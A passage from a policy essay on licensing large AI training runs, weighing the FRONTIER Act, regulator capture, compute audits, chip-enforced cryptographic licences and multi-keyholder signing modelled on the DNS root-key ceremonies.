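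The same companies would need licences for new models every few months. A developer might accept unfair treatment rather than sue, as Nvidia and AMD did when they accepted the US government's demand for a share of their revenue, because the same officials would soon decide on its next model. Repeated dealings also make corruption harder to trace, because a company could return a favour years later by hiring an official or giving the government access to its models.

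AI developers would be less useful for detecting each other's violations than fishing companies are. A fishing company that proves a competitor obtained 1,000 tonnes of quota unlawfully may receive some of that quota. An AI developer doesn't gain a training licence when a competitor loses one, but it does gain time while the competitor is delayed. That gives it a reason to report real violations, and also to exaggerate the dangers of a rival's model.

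Delay would give officials a powerful means of extortion. If the company with 20,000 chips rents them for $2 an hour each, it pays $960,000 a day whether or not it can start training. *Certified Safe* says that a 1938 law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Delays that long would cost the AI company about $58 million and $173 million. A deadline would protect the company, but if applications were approved automatically when it expired, a lost file could lead to the release of a dangerous model. It would be safer to send overdue applications to a different official and give public notice that the first had missed the deadline.

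### Checking the computation a developer declares

An auditor can check a declared total of operations against the number of chips, their speed and the training dates, or against the size of the model and the amount of training text. Training the most common kind of language model takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of text. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the threshold.

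Suppose the developer declares only 8 trillion tokens, which implies 4.8 × 10^25 operations, but its records show all 20,000 chips busy for 145 days, which implies about twice as many. The developer may have hidden half the training, or it may have used the chips for failed experiments or to answer customers' questions. Electricity bills would show how heavily the chips were used but not which jobs they ran. The auditor would need the software logs that record this, and those belong to the developer.

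In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a copy of a model's weights, which inspectors could later compare with the developer's account of the training. Inspectors could also restart training from one saved copy and check whether the result was close to the next copy. Repeating a randomly chosen 1% of the run would take the same 20,000 chips about a day and a half. Like the repeat pollution readings in Gujarat, these checks would make it risky to falsify the record. They would confirm only how the developer trained the model, not whether the model was safe.

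### Finding runs that nobody declares

Auditing declared training runs, like weighing the catch of licensed boats, doesn't detect operators who never applied for a licence. To find undeclared training runs, a government also has to track chips, data centres and cloud services. Research on tracking and detecting compute use is one of three urgent recommendations in *Certified Safe*.

The 2024 Senate bill would have covered large data centres and cloud providers as well as developers. It defined a covered data centre as one whose machines could together perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a site would reach the 10^26 threshold in a million seconds (about 12 days) at full speed, or in about 29 days at 40% of full speed. But the definition applied only to machines in the same place. A developer could link two sites, each with 60% of that capacity, neither of which would be covered, though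 the slower connections between them would make training less efficient.

Large sites are hard to hide because they need a lot of electricity, cooling and specialised equipment. A training run spread across ordinary cloud accounts would be harder to notice, especially if a different company held each account. A cloud provider may see only how many chips each customer rents, so an inspector would need to combine records from several providers and know the customers' beneficial owners.

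The FRONTIER Act would reveal only some of the owners of AI developers. A private developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more, a stricter rule than the 10% threshold that EITI encourages for mining. A listed company would have to name only owners of 50% or more, and most listed companies have no such owner. The penalty for operating without registration is $10,000 a day, about $3.7 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. Unless the higher fines elsewhere in the bill also apply, this would do little to deter a company that wanted to hide a training run.

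### Auditors whom developers choose and pay

Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer must hire an auditor each year to check whether it has followed its own safety plan. The largest must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether the plan is good enough and report to the developer and the under secretary at least every six months. The developer can't make the annual auditor's pay depend on the result, and Anthropic's draft has a similar rule for its evaluators.

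Even under a ban on paying for good results, auditors would still want to be hired again, as Gujarat's factory auditors did. Congress could copy the reforms that worked there, including assigning auditors at random and paying them from a common fund, if there were enough qualified auditors.

Qualified auditors will probably be scarce at first. Many people who understand frontier models work for the developers, used to, or hope to. Requiring auditors to wait two years before joining a company they have audited would reduce conflicts of interest, but it might discourage good candidates. The bill requires GAO, Congress's audit agency, to report every year on how many verifiers exist and whether they are independent of the industry.

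The bill also creates a new discretionary licence, because the under secretary decides who may act as a verifier. Each applicant must show that it is independent and that every element of its plan is adequate. She could use these broad tests to exclude a strict verifier or admit a friendly one. She could also delay the whole system by withholding licences. The largest developers' duty to hire a verifier begins no earlier than a year after she first licenses one that can take on a client, so it would never start if she licensed none.

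Verifiers would lose their licence if models they had approved failed to meet the risk standard, unless they had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would give them a reason to be careful, but a bad audit might go unnoticed for years until a catastrophe revealed it. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless they had caused death or serious injury by wilful misconduct. Fathom expects competition among verifiers to improve their methods, but it might instead make them more lenient, because developers choose which one to use.

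Secrecy makes audits harder to check. Developers may forbid the annual auditor to take notes, copy documents or remove them from the building. Some of these restrictions are sensible when the documents could help a thief steal a model, but an auditor without independent records can't easily defend a finding that the developer later disputes. A neutral body could keep sealed copies of the documents the auditor saw and open them only for a court or a second auditor.

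Nat Purser, who works for an institute that wants compulsory audits of all frontier developers, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models behave as they do. That difficulty is also a reason not to expect too much from audits.

### Who checks the officials?

Auditors of developers would not necessarily notice a corrupt regulator. The FRONTIER Act requires a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill does not require the Secretary to explain a decision to do nothing, and his twice-yearly reports to Congress need not list the warnings he ignored. He could protect a favoured developer without leaving any public record. Publishing the number of warnings and responses, without their details, would make this harder.

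State attorneys general would provide some protection, because those who opted in would receive the reports and could sue developers for breaking the Act. But if the federal attorney general sued first, the states would have to wait, so a weak federal case could delay a strong state one. The revised bill might also preserve stricter state laws. The original version was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

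The bill limits the Secretary's power to stop a model much more than export law did in June. He must describe the danger, state the conditions for lifting the order and send the order to Congress within three days. He must first give the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless there is no time. But a provisional order can last 45 days, and until the Secretary makes it final, a court can hear only constitutional claims against it. The developer can ask for a hearing, but the Secretary appoints the hearing officer or decides the case himself. The June order lasted 18 days, so a similar one could begin and end before a court considered whether the facts justified it.

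An order could also apply only to certain people or groups. This would be useful if a model were safe for hospitals to use but not the general public. However, it would let the Secretary choose the customers, as Lutnick did when he approved a list of trusted partners. The bill would require the Secretary to publish a final order, but not a provisional one.

Another clause would make the Act the only way for anyone in government, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. An official could avoid this clause by giving a different reason. Lutnick reportedly cited the danger that Anthropic's models would reach foreign military intelligence, and a future Secretary might argue that such a danger is an ordinary export matter. Anthropic's draft seems to close this gap by barring every other department from suspending a model, but that would also slow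 the government's response to an unforeseen emergency.

### Capture, abuse and the case against licensing

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considered licences for the most capable models and warned that licensing could lead to abuse of government powers and capture by industry. Its authors included employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would have needed the licences.

An official who controls training licences could do much more than take bribes. The official might approve a model only if it avoided criticism of the government, or if the company agreed to work for the military. The company might comply without a written demand. Corruptly awarding a fishing quota takes fish and money from other people, but control over AI models could also influence what millions of people read.

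Capture is likely because developers know much more about their models than officials do and write some of the proposed rules, as Anthropic has done. *Certified Safe* lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the supporters of approval regulation. They may sincerely fear the technology. Amodei has put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP. But a costly licence would also protect their companies from smaller competitors. Both motives can be present, so it is more useful to examine who the rules would exclude than to judge why developers support them.

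Some proposals would place little burden on small companies. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's framework covers companies that develop very large models and have yearly AI revenue above $500 million or a yearly AI research budget above $1 billion. Such thresholds reduce the risk that regulation will keep newcomers out, but they don't prevent large companies from obtaining weak rules for themselves.

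Critics of licensing object to its effect on power as well as its cost. Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power among the few who still had access to them. On this view, honest officials and good audits would not solve the problem, because the harm comes from deciding who may have the technology. Requiring a licence in one country might also push training abroad. Publishing test results, reporting incidents and making developers pay for the damage they cause might provide many of the same safety benefits.

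Making companies pay for damage afterwards works poorly when a disaster could cost more than the company is worth, and payment doesn't help if the harm is irreversible. This is the best argument for requiring permission in advance. But it applies only if officials can tell dangerous training runs from safe ones better than developers can, and forecasts of capability are not yet reliable enough to show that they can.

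The FRONTIER Act takes a middle position by letting companies train unless the Secretary stops them. Under a licensing system, an official can halt a harmless run by doing nothing. The Act makes extortion by delay harder, because a company that hears nothing can carry on. But it also gives companies a reason to bribe the Secretary to ignore a danger.

The FRONTIER Act would also do little to help decide whether a training run should start. A model that doesn't exist yet can rarely pose an imminent risk, so in most cases the Secretary would have to wait until training had produced something dangerous. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The government could, for instance, require a developer to correct a specific security failure by a deadline, and pass an outside check, before continuing a run. This would restrain careless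 developers without giving an official a general power to decide who may train a model.

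## Who could hold the permits for large training runs?

If a government licensed training runs, a custodian separate from the regulator should hold the permits, for the same reasons that a fisheries ministry should not keep its own quota register. The custodian could keep a legal register of permits, or hold the cryptographic keys to chips that will not perform a large run without a signed licence.

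### A register of training permits

The register would work much like one for fishing quotas. Suppose the regulator allows a developer to use 2 × 10^26 operations at two named data centres between March and September. The custodian checks that the regulator has published the decision, enters the permit in the register and gives it a number. Before starting the training run, the data centre's operator looks up the number, as a customs officer checks a wildlife permit at a port.

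The custodian couldn't count unissued permits, because a compute threshold doesn't set a total. It could still compare the computation auditors find with the amount stated on each permit.

A country could set up such a register quickly and cheaply, but it wouldn't physically stop a training run. If an operator starts a run without looking up the permit, inspectors may find out only after the model exists. Cryptographic licences are meant to prevent such runs.

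### A licence that the chip checks

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small "guarantee processor". This processor would monitor the data and instructions going to and from the chip, and could block work that lacked permission.

The permission would be a digital signature. The licensing authority signs with a private key, a secret number that only it knows. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but can't produce one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes one version in detail:

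1. The chip generates a random number for one-time use and sends it to the authority, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it.
3. The chip checks the signature and adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance, and the chip stops working when it reaches zero.

The one-time number prevents anyone from using the same licence twice. The chip needs no internet connection, because someone can carry the messages on a storage device.

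The authority could sign a licence for any use of the chip, for a class of work such as runs above a compute threshold, or for one training run. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to pass an audit first. The signature could come from one government, any one of several, or a majority of them.

The authority revokes a licence by declining to renew it, and the chip stops when the licence expires. An order to stop would be unreliable because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the expiring licence mechanism a "controllable pause button".

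The licence period determines how quickly the button works. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, notes that short licences let the authority act sooner but are more work for operators. A run on 20,000 chips might need 145 days to reach 10^26 operations. If the authority decides to stop it just after signing a 90-day licence, the chips can still complete about 62% of the run. With a seven-day licence, they can complete about 5%. But the developer would need 21 weekly licences to finish, and each renewal would give an official another chance to demand something in return.

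### Common rules and licences for one company

Chips could also enforce rules that are the same for everyone. For example, every chip could require a standard safety test at regular intervals during a large run, and stop the run if the model scored above a limit. Petrie and colleagues point out that an authority that issues individual licences can use them against one company, while whoever sets a common rule can't easily do so. An official who wanted to stop one developer would have to stop its competitors too.

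This is a strong argument for common rules, but they can still be unfair. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the study, warns that states with enough votes could agree to slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by one other state. Common rules also can't remove all discretion, because chips can't check everything that matters. If someone uses a model to look for flaws in software, the chip can't tell whether they want to repair the flaws or exploit them, so someone still has to make that judgement.

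Petrie and colleagues would also limit the licensing authority's power with a "baseline ruleset", a set of computations that chips always allow, even after a licence expires. They compare it to a bill of rights. The ruleset could cover small groups of chips and the use of models that authorities have already approved as safe. A developer that lost its licence could then keep serving its existing customers, but couldn't start a large new run. The ruleset would be hard to build, because authorities couldn't reliably correct a mistake in rules they had promised never to withdraw.

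### What exists today

No AI chip on sale appears to need a government's signature before performing a large training run. The nearest working technology identifies chips and estimates their location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that modern AI chips can prove their identity cryptographically and that engineers have demonstrated location checks on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, covers more than 100,000 chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the company now plans to require some overseas cloud providers to use it.

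The Chip Security Act, still a bill, would require chipmakers to track their most advanced products. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, notes that this tracking would reveal where a smuggled chip was but not disable it. One of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, plans a stricter proposal for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify an operating licence before going online. He had a similar plan for exported chips in 2025, according to Reuters.

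The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether even the simpler requirement is workable. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location measures untested and possibly unworkable. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could comply, but they put nothing in writing and the company has not confirmed it.

Most estimates for licensing hardware come from the people who propose it. Petrie's earlier paper, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), suggested that a change to the built-in software of existing chips such as the H100 could let them support licensing within about a year. His 2025 design would be harder to tamper with because it spreads thousands of small licence-checking circuits across each chip. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them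 would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. But Petrie acknowledges that new hardware takes years to design and make, and longer still to replace older chips. *Technical Options* estimates that a project costing between $10 million and $100 million could produce a deployable system in two to four years if the system proved easy to fit to existing machines.

Some researchers would avoid licensing individual runs. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes an October 2026 proposal under which, for perhaps ten years, chipmakers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make only chips designed to run existing ones. This would prevent officials from selling permission for new training runs on those chips, but it would also prevent anyone from approving a safe and useful run.

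### Dividing the power to sign

A person who can sign licences alone can sell them, so a chip could require signatures from several people. *Technical Options* includes a short program that does this for software updates. It counts valid signatures from a list of authorised signers, ignoring duplicates, and accepts the update once there are enough. The same method would work for licences.

Suppose there are five keyholders and a licence needs signatures from any three. Three corrupt holders can then issue a licence, or block every licence by refusing to sign, because only two holders remain. If four must sign, it takes four corrupt holders to issue a licence but only two to block one. In general, if k of n holders must sign, k can issue a licence and n − k + 1 can block it. These numbers always add up to n + 1, so requiring more signatures makes wrongful grants harder but wrongful refusals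 easier.

The table shows how large the effect can be if the five holders act independently and each has a 10% chance of signing a licence that should be refused and a 10% chance of refusing one that should be granted.

| Signatures needed | Chance of a wrongful grant | Holders who can block | Chance of a wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 4 | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 3 | 0.9% |
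| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 2 | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 1 | 41% |

As with two-person approval of register entries, most of this protection disappears if the same minister appoints all the holders and can dismiss them.

Keyholders stop a dangerous run the same way they wrongly block a safe one, by withholding their signatures. Under the three-of-five rule, three of them must refuse to sign before a run stops. A government could set different thresholds for different decisions. *International Security Applications* suggests something similar for common rules, which could be changed only if all the approving states agreed but extended by a majority. For training licences, the law might require four signatures to start a run and three to renew it. Two holders could then prevent a new run, but they couldn't ruin a developer by stopping a run halfway through. The drawback is that they would also need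 a third holder to stop a run that had become dangerous.

Sharing the power to sign also protects against lost keys. Under a three-of-five rule, the authority can still sign after losing two. If it permanently lost every key, the chips would stop for good, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

### The internet's root key

The internet already relies on a key that no one person can use alone. The domain name system translates names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and its top level is called the root zone. Digital signatures let computers check that nobody has altered the answers, and those signatures ultimately depend on the root key. IANA operates the key, and PTI, an affiliate of the nonprofit ICANN, runs IANA's work.

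IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate the device that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. By the formula above, blocking a signing would take refusals from five officers.

The operator's staff can't act alone either. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2024), each officer has a key to a safe deposit box, but opening the box also requires a second key held by the ceremony administrator, a trained staff member. The administrator may not enter the safe room or the ceremony room without a witness.

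The ceremonies usually take place four times a year. At each, the root key signs a set of working keys that will protect the root zone for three months. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, the ceremony on 16 July 2025 signed the keys for October to December, which left about 11 weeks to try again if something had gone wrong. According to its *DNSSEC Information*, IANA also publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs, so outsiders can check whether the ceremonies followed the scripts.

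A training regulator could copy the use of working keys. Five holders might meet every three months to authorise a working key, which an office would then use to sign individual licences. The holders would not have to meet every week, but the office could misuse the key until it expired, so the office would need its own two-person rule and a public log.

The July 2025 ceremony was the 58th, which is good evidence that people from separate organisations can keep a shared key in use for years. It is much weaker evidence that they could withstand bribery or political pressure, because crypto officers don't choose between rival companies and almost everyone wants the ceremony to succeed. A company would have far more reason to bribe a holder who could delay a competitor's training run.

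### Who might hold the keys?

Courts are independent of ministers and used to handling sealed documents, but a judge who had signed a licence could hardly rule later on whether it was lawful. Giving a key to the court's administrative staff would be safer, because the judges would remain free to hear complaints.

A national auditor has a similar conflict, because it shouldn't audit its own signatures. It could keep the log instead of signing. *International Security Applications* suggests that each signer's key could be kept in a device that numbers everything it signs, though the details need more research. If the public register listed licences 118, 119 and 121, the auditor would know to ask about number 120. Petrie and colleagues point out that it is easy to prove that an authority issued a licence but hard to prove that it did not secretly issue another, and the numbering would help with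 this.

Chipmakers might become custodians by default, because manufacturers of consumer devices already hold the keys that authorise software updates. Nvidia would know the technology better than any court, but it would also have a commercial reason to keep its best customers' chips running, so it should not hold enough keys to issue a licence alone.

Several states could share control if they didn't trust one another to license training fairly, but the effect would depend on how many of them had to sign a licence. Under one arrangement in *International Security Applications*, a licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so they would all have to agree to disable anyone's chips. That would protect developers from a hostile government, but a single reckless government could license a dangerous run. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance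 State* defends the opposite arrangement, part of a proposed US–China deal called Plan A, under which either country could halt the chips at any time. That would make dangerous runs easier to stop, but either country could also threaten to stop the other's industry during an unrelated dispute.

The keyholders for a country acting alone could be, for example, a court registry, a technical standards body, the central bank, an allied government and a person chosen by the parliamentary opposition. Most importantly, no single official should be able to appoint, pay or dismiss three of them.

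### One point of control over every developer

Even well-chosen keyholders could stop the machines by doing nothing, a power that no fisheries minister has. A minister who cancels a quota still has to send inspectors if the boat goes to sea. Petrie and colleagues accept that a global system for controlling computation would have "significant potential for abuse".

Astral Codex Ten argues that critics exaggerate the danger to liberty. Plan A would make chip factories, buyers and data centres register and accept inspections, much as the United States already regulates addictive medicines. The comparison is a fair answer to objections about registration but a less convincing one about the off-switch, because a drug regulator can't disable pills that a pharmacy has already sold.

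Licensing power would be less dangerous if it covered only large training runs. If chips needed a licence for every use, a dispute among keyholders could shut down services that hospitals and banks rely on. A baseline ruleset could prevent this, and so could using separate chips for training and everyday use. Petrie also suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, which would limit the damage if someone stole a key.

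### Emergencies and foreign chips

Keyholders may be unreachable in an emergency. To allow for broken communications, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or physical delivery as a backup. The law could also let two holders extend a run by three days while they tried to reach the others. The 20,000 chips in the earlier example would perform only about 2% of the full run in that time, so a corrupt pair could do limited harm if the law barred consecutive extensions.

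Waiting for a licence to expire is too slow in an emergency when a training run has to stop within the hour. Officials would still need the power to order the data centre to shut down the run, and a court would review the order soon afterwards.

Foreign chips are a more lasting limit. A licensing system would cover only chips built to check for licences, and countries with their own chip industries could keep making chips without that check. Buyers might prefer those if they distrusted the keyholders. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as backdoors, which the company denies, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Foreign buyers would have much more reason to worry about a chip that another government could switch off. Petrie and colleagues would try to win their trust by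 publishing the design and letting other countries inspect sample chips. Giving foreign governments some of the keys might also help.

### A custodian that has to obey

Petrie deliberately leaves open how the authority should decide who gets a licence, and custody helps least with that decision. The keyholders, like the custodian of a fishing register, would have to sign a properly authorised licence even if the regulator had taken a bribe for it. Before signing, they could check that the regulator had published its reasons, that the named auditor had reported and that the amount of computation matched the decision.

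Renewals need a different rule. If the keyholders must stop signing whenever the regulator tells them to, they can't protect a developer from the treatment Frank Roncarelli received from Quebec's premier. The law could instead require them to keep renewing a licence until they have received a written revocation order with reasons and the developer has had ten days to ask a judge to suspend the order. An official then couldn't end a training run just by failing to act on a renewal. If the danger were urgent, the regulator could order an immediate stop, which would lapse after a few days unless a judge confirmed it.
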